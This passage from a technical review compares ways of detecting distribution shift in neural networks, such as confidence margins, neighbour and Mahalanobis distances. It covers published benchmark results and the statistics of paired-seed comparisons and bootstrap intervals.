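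| Detectron, which fine-tunes models to disagree | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Test of softmax outputs | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.89 |

D3M was competitive with Detectron, which needs the training data and extra training for each check. On the heart disease data, however, D3M's detection rate had a standard deviation of 0.33 across ten runs, and D3M did worse with 20 patients per batch than with 10.

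The test on a harmless shift used hospital records. A model trained on data from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days lost little or no accuracy on data from later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the model was trained only on patients aged 18 to 52 and then tested on older ones, accuracy fell clearly and D3M detected the change.

Like the confidence margin, D3M probably has trouble with shifts that make the network confidently wrong, as with the robotic surgery frames. It draws its alternative predictions from the network's class probabilities, so most disagreements should come from inputs on which the network is unsure. When the network is confidently wrong, the alternative predictions may agree with the wrong answer. D3M's calibration batches consist of independent random draws from the held-out data, so a batch of consecutive video frames could also exceed the normal range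 without any shift.

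## What direct comparisons have found

No published study appears to have run the most useful experiment, which would train the same network from several random seeds and score the same inputs by margin and by neighbour distance on each copy. The experiment would test a mean shift, a variance shift and a broader covariate shift separately. Existing comparisons mostly use the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit or the energy instead of the margin, and several use class centres instead of neighbours. Many test only one trained network. Some measure how well a score separates shifted inputs from normal ones, while others measure how well it separates wrong predictions from right ones, and a score can do well on one of these tasks but badly on the other.

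### Familiar classes in new kinds of picture

Gabetni and colleagues come closest for covariate shift. They used a ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, trained on ImageNet. They tested it on four collections that keep ImageNet's classes but change the pictures:

- ImageNet-V2 (near shift): new photographs, collected by repeating the original procedure
- GenImage (near shift): pictures of the same classes from image generators
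- ImageNet-C (far shift): ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths
- ImageNet-R (far shift): paintings, sketches and other renditions

These are the AUROC values, which come without seeds or error bars:

| Score | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.575 | 0.592 | 0.747 | 0.670 |
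| The same after temperature scaling | 0.574 | 0.588 | 0.752 | 0.774 |
| Maximum logit | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.749 | 0.748 |
| Energy | 0.543 | 0.532 | 0.737 | 0.725 |
| GEN | 0.580 | 0.577 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.751 | 0.860 |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour | 0.583 | 0.595 | 0.750 | 0.860 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.506 | 0.616 | 0.843 | 0.555 |

(GEN is a kind of entropy computed from the softmax probabilities, with extra weight on the small ones.)

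On the near shifts, neighbour distance and softmax confidence performed almost equally well, and neither was much use on a single image. Both are more useful on a batch. If the calibration set is very large, the standard error of an AUROC estimated from n independent images is about √(1/(12n)) when there is no shift. An AUROC of 0.583 is therefore 3 standard errors above chance with about 110 images, and an AUROC of 0.575 reaches that level with about 130.

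Neighbour distance had a clear lead only on ImageNet-R. A lead of about 9 points over softmax is more believable there than the 19 points implied by the softmax figure of 0.670, which is probably wrong. Temperature scaling changed the softmax result by at most half a point on the other three collections, and it is hard to see why it would add 10 points on this one. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the same rankings, barely changed with scaling, from 0.722 to 0.721. The lead over GEN was only 3 points. The energy results also need caution, because on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R they are identical to those of two other methods that first alter the network's activations.

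The size of the shift doesn't explain where neighbour distance outperforms output scores. In the network's last layer, the cosine distance from ImageNet's average feature vector was 0.34 for ImageNet-R and between 0.22 and 0.38 for ImageNet-C, depending on the strength of the corruption. Both are large mean shifts, but on ImageNet-C neighbour distance only matched softmax confidence, and GEN outperformed both methods. Corruption may lower the network's confidence as well as move the features, which would make the shift detectable from the output scores.

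The choice of neighbour method mattered more than the choice between neighbours and confidence. The local outlier factor beat plain neighbour distance by 9 points on ImageNet-C and lost to it by 30 on ImageNet-R. A difference in layers could explain this pattern. In the network's sixth block, the corrupted images in ImageNet-C lay about twice as far from ImageNet as the paintings and sketches in ImageNet-R did (roughly 0.07 against 0.04). In the last layer, the paintings and sketches were farther away than all but the most heavily corrupted images. Gabetni and colleagues also found that normal and shifted images formed the most cleanly separated clusters in the middle blocks.

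#### Learning from the incoming images

Near shifts become much easier to detect when a monitor can learn from the shifted images themselves. The method that Gabetni and colleagues propose, S-PUNA, starts with images known to be normal and an unlabelled pool that mixes normal and shifted ones:

1. Take feature vectors from the network's sixth block and rank the pool by distance to the nearest training images.
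2. Label the 30 closest pool images normal and the 30 farthest shifted.
3. For each remaining image, compute the average distance to its 100 nearest images in each group. Add to each group the 1,500 images that belong to it most clearly.
4. Repeat until the *spectral entropy* of the shifted group falls. This measures how evenly the group's features spread over different directions.
5. Train a small classifier on the labels.

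When half the pool was shifted, the average AUROC was 0.979 on the near shifts and 0.985 on the far ones. A simpler neighbour method that spread labels only from the normal images reached 0.544 and 0.748.

S-PUNA is not directly comparable with the scores in the table, because those scores never use shifted images. Its performance also depends on the initial images. With 100 per group instead of 30, its AUROC on ImageNet-V2 fell from 0.963 to 0.500. When only 5% of the pool was shifted, its average over all four collections was 0.916. A detector that had learned from one shift could also fail on another. After learning from ImageNet-C, it scored 0.568 on GenImage. DisCoPatch, a detector trained with labelled examples of both kinds, also did much better on some shifts than others. It reached 0.906 and 0.929 on the near shifts but only 0.720 on ImageNet-R, well below plain neighbour distance.

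The stopping rule in step 4 relies on a lemma that is false as stated, which says that a small number of normal images in the shifted group always lowers the group's spectral entropy. Suppose the shifted group's features have variances of 9 and 1 in two directions, the normal images have the same variances, and the two averages differ by 2 in the direction with the smaller variance. If normal images make up a tenth of the group, the smaller variance rises to 1.36, which makes the spread more even and raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.39. The lemma holds when the variances are equal in every direction. The good results suggest that the rule often works in practice, but an operator couldn't rely on it to catch every contaminated group.

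### Neighbours in a separate encoder

The neighbours can come from another network's features instead of the classifier's own. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, searched for them with DINOv2. Their score, *embedding density*, is the average cosine similarity between an input and its N nearest ImageNet training images, and N = 1 worked best for detecting shift. They compared it with scores from two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-101 and the small vision transformer DeiT-Tiny. They took the shifted images from ImageNet-V2 and from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. They kept only the ObjectNet classes that are also in ImageNet, so this is again a covariate shift.

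| Score | Features or outputs | ImageNet-V2, AUROC | ObjectNet, AUROC | ObjectNet, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | ResNet-101 | 0.623 | 0.889 | 0.589 |
| Energy | ResNet-101 | 0.592 | 0.900 | 0.411 |
| Mahalanobis distance | ResNet-101 | 0.568 | 0.895 | 0.315 |
| ODIN | DeiT-Tiny | 0.588 | 0.888 | 0.458 |
| Energy | DeiT-Tiny | 0.586 | 0.798 | 0.612 |
| Mahalanobis distance | DeiT-Tiny | 0.585 | 0.724 | 0.634 |
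| Embedding density | DINOv2 | 0.587 | 0.851 | 0.443 |

ODIN normally combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input. For ResNet-101, tuning set the temperature to 1 and left the input unchanged, which reduces ODIN to the plain maximum softmax probability. The top row therefore tests softmax confidence directly. Confidence had a higher AUROC than embedding density on both collections, but embedding density missed fewer shifted images on ObjectNet at the usual threshold.

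The comparison changes both the score and the network, which Kazanskii and Kasianov acknowledge, and they don't present it as a controlled benchmark. Comparing scores on the same network is more informative. On ResNet-101, energy and Mahalanobis distance had almost the same AUROC on ObjectNet, and distance had the better FPR95. On DeiT-Tiny, energy had the higher average, but its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.137. That deviation is across three groups of classes, not repeated training runs, so it shows how much the result depends on which objects are in the pictures.

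Kazanskii and Kasianov also used neighbours, accepting a prediction only if enough training images lay within a chosen distance of the input. They then measured how accuracy improved as they accepted fewer predictions. On their scale, 0 means no improvement and 1 means that every accepted prediction is correct. For ResNet-101 on ImageNet-V2, the result was 0.41 with DINOv2 features and 0.17 with features from MobileNet-V2, a small network trained on ImageNet alone. MobileNet-V2's feature vectors are longer, with 1,000 numbers against DINOv2's 768.

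The encoder's training data seem to explain most of these differences. DINOv2 beat its predecessor by 0.04 to 0.07 when both had vectors of the same length, while larger models in the older family gained only 0.01 to 0.03. The experiment had no confidence baseline, so we can't tell whether accepting the most confident predictions would have improved accuracy more.

### Two collections of aerial photographs

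*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* compares the two kinds of score under natural covariate shift. The researchers trained three kinds of network on RESISC45, a collection of aerial scenes, then showed them scenes of the same types from two other collections, AID and UCMerced. The largest fall in accuracy, from 98.2% to 84.4%, was for a ResNet-18 on UCMerced. These are the scores for that case, given without any spread over repeated training runs:

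| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.724 | 0.830 | 0.25 ms |
| Maximum logit | 0.726 | 0.834 | 0.15 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.773 | 0.854 | 3.71 ms |

Mahalanobis distance had the best AUROC of the six methods tested, but softmax confidence had the lowest FPR95. At the FPR95 threshold, softmax confidence detects about 17 in 100 shifted images and Mahalanobis distance about 15, so both miss most of them. Without repeated training runs, a difference that small could easily be noise.

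Mahalanobis distance took about 15 times as long to compute as softmax confidence. These times exclude the network's own computation, which both scores need, so the relative increase in total time would be smaller. An extra 3.5 milliseconds could still matter on a drone that has to react within milliseconds. The paper did not test neighbour distance, which requires a search through the training examples instead of a covariance matrix.

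The shift is again much easier to detect from a batch than from a single image. By the same calculation as before, an AUROC of 0.773 would be 3 standard errors above chance with about 10 independent images, and 0.724 with about 15. The paper's own batch tests compare the feature vectors themselves. One of them, the Cramér–von Mises test, reliably detected the change from windows of 16 images. It resembles the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test but sums the squared gaps between the two distributions instead of taking the largest gap.

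### Thirty runs on changing graphs

*Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) reports a comparison with many more runs, on a different kind of data. Its models make predictions about networks of connected items, such as people and their contacts. Its monitor tracks the explanations of the model's predictions and raises an alarm when they change. The baselines compare the structure of the data, such as how many connections each item has, without using the model.

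Under covariate shift, a statistical guarantee on the model's predictions failed in all 30 runs, which used different seeds. The explanation monitor, which is tied to the model's behaviour, raised no alarm in any run, while two structural baselines, which compare the data directly, raised alarms in 100% and 97% of runs. In the other harmful changes, both kinds of monitor gave advance warning, and the baseline that counts connections gave more of it (8 time steps against 3). Neither kind of monitor uses a confidence margin or a neighbour search, so the result applies only loosely to those methods.

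### New classes and the shape of the features

The broadest comparison, by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, uses a different kind of shift. They trained networks on four collections of small photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They took the shifted images from six other collections, including house numbers, textures, and indoor and outdoor scenes. They sorted these into near, mid and far groups with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch in three ways, and fine-tuned a vision transformer. They ran each combination of network and training method with five random seeds.

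They measured performance by ranking inputs from least to most suspicious and accepting more and more of them. One measure averages the error rate among the accepted inputs over all acceptance rates. The other averages the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. A statistical test then identified the group of scores that it could not distinguish from the best one. These are the scores that appeared most often in the top groups:

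| What the score must detect | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| The network's mistakes on normal images | GEN, maximum softmax probability | GEN, maximum softmax probability |
| Near shift | Energy, maximum logit, often NNGuide | No consistent winner |
| Mid shift | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far shift | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

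On VGG-13, output scores performed best when the new images were similar to the training data, but scores that use the arrangement of the features overtook them as the images became more different. On the transformer, most of the best-performing scores for mid and far shifts measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the span of the training features' main directions.

These results don't directly compare the margin with neighbours, because the 20 scores include neither the logit margin nor plain neighbour distance. The paper calls energy and the maximum logit "margin-based", but adding the same constant to every logit changes both scores and leaves the margin the same. NNGuide is the closest to a neighbour method. It multiplies the input's energy-based score by a measure of how similar the input is to its nearest training examples and how confidently the network classifies them,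 so it belongs to both families.

CTM uses the angle between the feature vector and the class averages. fDBD is grouped with the feature methods but resembles a margin. It computes the distance from the feature vector to each decision boundary, which is the logit gap divided by ‖w_i − w_j‖, and averages it over the other classes. It then divides this average by the feature vector's distance from the average training feature. If an input moves far out in one direction, the logit gap and the distance from the average training feature both grow, so their ratio levels off, which removes the margin's main weakness far from the data. fDBD's success on VGG-13 suggests that a margin corrected for distance can compete with scores that use class averages or neighbours, without storing any training examples.

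#### What decides the winner

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the changing order of the scores to *neural collapse*. Late in training, the feature vectors of each class tend to gather around their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and each class's weight vector in the final layer lines up with that class's average. Scores based on class averages and decision boundaries did better in networks with stronger collapse, while scores based on gradients or on the main directions of the features did better in networks with weaker collapse.

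To test this, they took eight measurements of collapse in each trained network and checked whether the detectors ranked similarly on networks with similar measurements. The correlation was between 0.59 and 0.68 for the transformer and two of the VGG-13 training methods, and 0.31 for the third VGG-13 method. The most useful measurement was usually how evenly the final layer's weight vectors pointed away from one another. These correlations don't establish that changing a network's collapse would change which detector performs best.

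They also trained a model to predict a shortlist of good detectors from these measurements, using only the VGG-13 networks, and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. The model needs no shifted data from the new network. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all detectors was 51% smaller for near shifts, and 84% smaller for far ones, than the gap for CTM, the strongest fixed choice. But this comparison favours the shortlist, which held four to seven detectors on average and was scored by whichever turned out best. An operator would still have to choose one of them without shifted data. It would have been fairer to compare the shortlist with a fixed list of the same length.

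Keeping only the main directions of the training features improved Mahalanobis distance on VGG-13 in 50 of 64 comparisons, but not enough to match the best scores. It also improved CTM, fDBD and NNGuide in 70–80% of cases. On the transformer, the largest gain came from using only the main directions of the predicted class. Keeping only the main directions probably works better for detecting new classes than changes of style, because domain-sensitivity collapse leaves much of the evidence about style in the minor directions. The training loss also mattered, as Mahalanobis distance was among the best scores for far shifts on VGG-13 networks trained with a loss that lets them abstain.

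### Catching mistakes when nothing has shifted

Confidence has its strongest results on familiar data. *ShiftGuard* trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from a single seed and tested how well each score separated its 708 mistakes from its 9,292 correct answers on the normal test images:

| Score | AUROC for mistakes | Mistakes among the 5,000 most trusted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.923 | 8 |
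| Distance to the predicted class's centre | 0.822 | 48 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 8 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 |

The researchers resampled the test images 2,000 times and compared the two scores on the same images each time. The gap between distance and softmax confidence was 0.101, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.110. The interval accounts for chance in which images were in the test set, but not for randomness in training.

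The gap also affected how many predictions could be accepted. The researchers wanted to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of accepted predictions would be wrong. With 1,000 labelled calibration images, softmax confidence met this limit while accepting 84.8% of the test images, compared with 62.0% for distance. With 250 calibration images, softmax confidence could still accept 71%, but no distance threshold met the limit. A noisier score lets more mistakes into the accepted group, and a small calibration set allows few mistakes before the guarantee fails.

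Adding distance to confidence and entropy made the result worse. This reflects the method of combining them more than distance itself, because giving distance a weight of zero would have matched the 0.924 obtained without it. The weights were fitted on only 1,000 images, 76 of which the network misclassified, and were chosen to give accurate error probabilities instead of a good ranking. The class centres were also rough, since each was averaged from about 90 images, and the distance ignored correlations between features.

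Despite its name, the paper makes no claim about distribution shift. Its result agrees with that of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who ran a five-seed comparison on two other types of network and also found that softmax-based scores were best at detecting mistakes on normal images.

### How the target changes the ranking

The results on aerial photographs show how much the two goals can differ. At its accuracies on RESISC45 and UCMerced, the ResNet-18 would misclassify about 18 of 1,000 normal images and 156 of 1,000 shifted ones.

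- A perfect detector of errors flags those 174 images and no others. As a detector of shift, it has an AUROC of only 0.57, because it treats the other 844 shifted images as normal.
- A perfect detector of shift flags all 1,000 shifted images. It catches 156 of the 174 errors but also rejects 844 correct answers, and its AUROC for errors is 0.72.

A score may have a lower AUROC for detecting shift only because it doesn't flag shifted images that the network classifies correctly. The AUROC of 0.724 for softmax confidence on these photographs is far above what a perfect error detector would get. An operator who wants to stop wrong answers can't tell from the published figures whether to prefer softmax confidence or Mahalanobis distance.

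Guérin and colleagues tested whether this happens with real monitors. They used a ResNet and a DenseNet, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or house numbers. For each training set they used three collections of new classes, three covariate shifts (brightness, blur and coarser pixels) and three kinds of adversarial attack, which made 54 tests across the two networks. Four of the monitors used the network's output: the maximum softmax probability, the energy, and a version of each that first caps unusually large activations. The other two, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, used its features. Outside-the-Box stores the range of each feature in the training data and rejects any input that falls outside those ranges.

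They compared every pair of monitors over the 54 tests, separately for detecting shifted data and detecting errors, and the two sets of results differed. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching shifted inputs. Capping large activations also seemed more useful for detecting errors than for detecting shift. Each scored monitor used the threshold that best balanced its catches and false alarms. An operator could find that threshold only with labelled examples of what the monitor should reject.

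In the same experiments, building Outside-the-Box without the training images that the network misclassified raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at 68%. Removing these images can help because a few odd examples can greatly widen a feature's range. A neighbour monitor could similarly leave misclassified examples out of its reference set, so that a new input close to a known mistake would no longer count as well supported. The experiments didn't test this, and it would make the monitor worse at detecting distribution shift, because some of the removed examples are rare but normal inputs.

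### Where the results conflict

Sorted by what changed, what the score had to detect and where its features came from, the results look like this:

| Change | Target | Features or network | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the same classes | Shift | ViT-B/16, ResNet-101, DeiT-Tiny, DINOv2 | None, with AUROC between 0.51 and 0.62 |
| Corrupted photographs | Shift | ViT-B/16 | Neighbour distance and softmax level; GEN and local outlier factor ahead |
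| Paintings and sketches | Shift | ViT-B/16 | Neighbour and Mahalanobis distance |
| Objects in unusual positions | Shift | DINOv2 against classifier outputs | Energy and softmax in AUROC |
| Another aerial collection | Shift | ResNet-18 | Mahalanobis distance in AUROC, softmax in FPR95 |
| Other datasets, near | Shift | VGG-13 | Energy, maximum logit |
| Other datasets, far | Shift | VGG-13 | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide |
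| Other datasets, far | Shift | Fine-tuned transformer | Mostly residual-based scores |
| None | Errors | ResNet-18, VGG-13, transformer | Softmax-based scores |

The clearest disagreement is between the paintings and sketches, where neighbours did better, and the objects in unusual positions, where they did worse. Both are large shifts with familiar classes. One possible reason is the encoder. DINOv2 learned from 142 million varied images and may place a chair on its side close to an upright one, which would make distance to neighbours a weak sign of the shift. When Kazanskii and Kasianov measured distance in ResNet-101's own features, most of the deficit in AUROC disappeared. The kind of change may also matter. Sun and colleagues' original lead over energy also came entirely from a collection with a very different look, photographs of textures. Running both scores on one network, with both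 the paintings and sketches and the objects in unusual positions, would separate the two explanations.

Energy was among the best scores for near shifts on VGG-13 and among the weakest on ViT-B/16, but the two studies define "near" differently. In one, the images come from other datasets, mostly with classes the network never learned, and may produce lower logits overall. In the other, the images show the network's own classes and often produce logits as high as before the shift. The networks also differ, and that alone may explain the disagreement.

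On the aerial photographs, Mahalanobis distance beat softmax confidence in AUROC but not in FPR95. On ObjectNet with ResNet-101, it beat energy in FPR95 but not in AUROC. In both cases, an operator who plans to accept 95% of normal inputs would go by FPR95 and therefore choose the method with the lower AUROC.

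## Comparing detectors across paired random seeds

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs with identical settings produce different networks. The two networks usually have about the same accuracy, but their feature vectors can differ a lot, and a detector that works well on one may work badly on the other. A fair comparison of the confidence margin with neighbour distance therefore needs several networks.

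### What changes from one run to the next

| Source of randomness | Affects the margin? | Affects neighbour distance? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and order of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Draw of the reference set, if it is a sample of the training data | No | Yes |
| Draw of the normal and shifted test inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Generated shift, such as a noise pattern or the direction of a mean shift | Yes | Yes |

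Researchers often control several sources of randomness with one seed. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that watch reinforcement-learning agents, a single integer seeds the environment, the noise in the agent's actions, the collection of normal data and the detector's starting state. This makes a run easy to repeat, but if two seeds give different results, nobody can tell which of the four sources is responsible. Giving each source its own seed solves this problem without any drawback.

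The margin responds very differently to mean shifts along the class boundary and across it, so if the shift is generated in a single random direction, the choice of direction can determine which detector does better. Researchers should generate the shift in the inputs rather than in the feature vectors. The 17th feature of one network has no particular relation to the 17th feature of a network trained from another seed, so adding 4 to it would produce a different shift in each network.

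### How much the seed matters

Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet on CIFAR-100 ten times each, changing only the seed. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.3 percentage points for both. When they tested the ResNets on images of house numbers, the AUROC of neighbour distance had a standard deviation of 0.149, and the best and worst seeds were 0.50 apart. Depending on the seed, neighbour distance could be the best or the worst of the seven scores they tested.

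Their supplement gives more detail on the same ten networks. The last two columns use a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images:

| Score | Area under precision–recall curve | Its standard deviation | House numbers detected | Gap between best and worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.838 | 0.014 | 26% | 8 points |
| Maximum logit | 0.829 | 0.015 | 23% | 10 points |
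| Mahalanobis distance | 0.771 | 0.065 | 26% | 40 points |
| Local outlier factor | 0.818 | 0.074 | 38% | 50 points |
| Neighbour distance | 0.745 | 0.133 | 19% | 47 points |

Feature-based scores varied far more across seeds than output-based ones. Szyc and colleagues suggest that the seed changes the network's internal representation a lot but its decision boundaries only a little. Training rewards correct answers, so it constrains the boundaries directly, but it doesn't determine where the network places a house number in its internal representation.

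Not every ranking changed with the seed, though. When the shifted images came from CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like the training data, energy, maximum logit and softmax confidence ranked first, second and third by area under the precision–recall curve on all ten ResNets. Results in *RankOOD* (2025) show a similar contrast for networks trained on CIFAR-100. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.707 ± 0.064 on house numbers, but its spread was only 0.002 on CIFAR-10 photographs. The spread for softmax confidence was 0.009 or less on both.

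*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives no error bars, reporting that the seed did not affect its results. The seed can easily have no effect when an experiment uses a fixed pretrained network, because it then controls little. Such a finding would not show that the results stay the same when the network is retrained.

Other details that papers seldom report had effects of a similar size. The maximum logit's AUROC on house numbers ranged from 0.70 to 0.89 across three public versions of ResNet with accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5%. Results on house numbers also fluctuated between training epochs after accuracy had settled.

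The output scores also varied with how the data was divided into training and test sets. For MobileNet with CIFAR-10 as the shifted data, the share of shifted images that the maximum logit detected had a standard deviation of 23 points across divisions, compared with 0.7 points across seeds. The values spanned only 54 points, so they must have bunched near both ends of that range to give such a large standard deviation. That looks more like two kinds of run than ordinary noise, so the result is worth checking before anyone relies on it.

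### Redrawing the reference set

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured how much a detector's scores depend on the choice of reference examples, without retraining the network. They redrew the reference set 200 times, sampling with replacement within each class, and recorded the standard deviation of each input's score, which they call the *verdict instability*.

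Their detector uses the distance to the nearest class centre, plus a penalty for inputs unusually close to the centre of the whole dataset. When the penalty is zero, the instability is approximately

σ / √n,

where n is the number of reference examples in the nearest class, and σ is the standard deviation of that class along the line from its centre to the input. The formula follows from how averages behave. Redrawing the examples moves the class centre by a random amount proportional to 1/√n, and to a first approximation only movement towards or away from the input changes the distance.

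With the penalty included, the formula explained 82% to 97% of the variation in instability between inputs, in datasets with 3 to 1,000 classes. The number of reference examples in each class matters most when classes differ in size. In a collection of skin images, the rarest of seven conditions had 80 reference examples and the most common had 4,693. Replacing each class's count with the average reduced the variation explained from 92% to 28%.

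Suppose σ is 0.5 for both of those classes, and an input's score is 0.05 from the alarm threshold. For the rare class, the instability is 0.056, so a new reference set would move the score across the threshold about 19% of the time. For the common class, the instability is 0.007, so a crossing is practically impossible.

Inputs far from the training data had the most reproducible scores. They tended to lie in directions in which the classes vary little, so σ was small. Rejecting the inputs with the highest Mahalanobis distance therefore left a set whose average instability was 3% to 13% higher than after rejecting inputs at random. Lee and Kang found this increase in all ten seeds. Reproducible scores can still be wrong, so this result doesn't count against using distance to detect shift.

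They did not resample a neighbour detector's reference set, and their method, sampling with replacement, would bias the distances for small k. Each resample has about a 37% chance of omitting any given example, so the distance to the nearest neighbour can only stay the same or grow. Drawing separate reference sets from a larger pool avoids this bias. Drawing more sets still measures only the effect of the reference set, so 20 sets for each of five networks do not amount to 100 independent runs.

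### Scoring both detectors on the same network

Pairing removes the part of the variation that both detectors share:

1. Choose a seed and train one network with it, stopping by a rule fixed in advance.
2. Draw the reference set and generate the shifted inputs.
3. Score the same normal and shifted inputs with both detectors.
4. Record the neighbour AUROC minus the margin AUROC.
5. Repeat with a new seed, and analyse only the differences.

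Here are invented results for five seeds:

| Seed | Neighbour distance | Margin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.834 | 0.792 | 0.042 |
| Standard deviation | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.0084 |

The standard error of the mean difference is 0.0084/√5, or about 0.0037. For five seeds, Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom gives a 95% interval that extends 2.776 standard errors either side of the mean. The interval is 0.042 ± 0.010, or about 0.032 to 0.052.

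Ignoring the pairing means treating the table as ten separate networks. The standard error is then √(0.040²/5 + 0.032²/5), or 0.023, and the interval runs from about −0.011 to 0.095. This interval includes zero, although neighbour distance did better on every seed.

The variance of the difference explains why the two intervals are so unlike:

Var(N − M) = Var(N) + Var(M) − 2 Cov(N, M).

In the example, both detectors do well on the same seeds, with a correlation above 0.99, so the last term cancels nearly all of the first two. An unpaired experiment would need about 186 networks per detector to reach the same standard error.

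Comparing the two detectors' separate intervals, 0.785 to 0.883 and 0.752 to 0.832, is no better. They overlap, but *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), which compares ways of training a deepfake detector, warns that judging correlated results by such overlap hides real differences.

Pairing helps much less when one detector varies far more than the other, because the standard deviation of a difference can't be smaller than the gap between the two standard deviations. For the ResNets of Szyc and colleagues, the area under the precision–recall curve had a standard deviation of 0.133 for neighbour distance and 0.014 for softmax confidence, so the difference had a standard deviation of at least 0.119. With ten seeds, the paired interval extends roughly 0.09 to 0.11 either side of softmax's average lead of 0.094, so ten seeds are barely enough to tell which detector was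 better. Narrowing the interval to ±0.02 would take well over 100 networks.

### How many seeds to run

With few seeds, the estimate of the standard deviation is imprecise, so the t multiplier is larger. A *sign-flip test* does not assume that the differences are normally distributed. If the two detectors are equally good and the differences are symmetric around zero, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. The test computes the average difference for every combination of signs and reports the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

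| Seeds | t multiplier | Half-width of the 95% interval, in standard deviations | Smallest possible two-sided sign-flip p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.706 | 8.98 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4.303 | 2.48 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.776 | 1.24 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 2.571 | 1.05 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 2.262 | 0.72 | 0.002 |

With five seeds, the paired differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible sign combinations. In the example all the differences are positive, so only the all-positive and all-negative combinations give an average as extreme, and p is 2/32, or 0.0625. This is the smallest p possible with five seeds, so reaching 0.05 takes at least six. The t test gives p ≈ 0.0004 for the same data because it also uses the small spread of the differences, but it requires them to be roughly normal.

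In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) compared two versions of their image classifier across three paired seeds. Accuracy differed by 0.100 percentage points on average, with a paired 95% interval from −0.622 to 0.822, which is too wide to tell which version is more accurate. The interval uses 4.303, the t-distribution multiplier for three seeds. Using the normal-distribution multiplier of 1.96 would have shrunk the interval by more than half without adding any evidence.

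Rare bad seeds are a risk for every method. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, examined a public collection of 1,000 copies of a small CIFAR-10 network, each trained from its own seed. Most had similar accuracy, but the worst was 8 points below the median. A sample of five seeds has a 77% chance of including none of the worst 5% of runs, and an interval computed from such a sample does not show that those runs exist.

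### Resampling seeds and test inputs together

Scoring 10,000 test images with one network is one repetition of the experiment, not 10,000, because every score depends on the same seed. Szyc and colleagues kept one ResNet fixed and repeatedly drew a different sample of house-number images. The AUROC of neighbour distance was 0.878, with a standard deviation of only 0.0017. The standard deviation across seeds was almost 90 times as large.

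An interval based on test inputs alone applies only to the trained networks that were tested. *TriScore* (2026) resamples its test images 500 times, using the same images for every detector and keeping the trained networks fixed. On one network, its new score led GEN by 0.44 AUROC points, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.82. This result is useful to an operator deploying that exact network, but it does not establish which detector suits networks trained that way in general. The interval from ShiftGuard's single seed has the same limitation.

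*PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows that resampling test examples and comparing paired seeds can lead to different conclusions. It tests detectors of prompt injection, in which text given to a language model contains instructions meant to hijack it. A change in training data lowered one detector's result by 0.071. Resampling the test examples gave an interval that excluded zero, but paired tests across five seeds gave p-values of about 0.13. With five seeds, the signed-rank test (a sign-flip test on ranks) cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so the paper uses the resampling of examples as its main evidence. Running more seeds would have been better, because resampling examples cannot show whether an effect persists when the detector is retrained.

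If every network scores the same test inputs, the t interval doesn't account for variation from the choice of those inputs. An unusually favourable set of images raises all five differences together, so the spread between them doesn't show the effect. The interval of 0.032 to 0.052 therefore reflects only the variation from retraining the networks, with this test set held fixed.

A joint bootstrap includes both sources. Knopov and Shvai use one to compare two training methods. They choose training runs at random with replacement, separately for each method, then draw one set of normal inputs and one of shifted inputs for all the chosen runs. For two detectors on the same networks, the seeds must stay paired:

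1. From S seeds, draw S with replacement. Each drawn seed brings both detectors' scores with it.
2. Draw normal test inputs with replacement, and separately draw shifted ones. Use these same inputs for every network and both detectors.
3. Recompute both AUROCs for each drawn seed, and average the differences.
4. Repeat 2,000 times, and report the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

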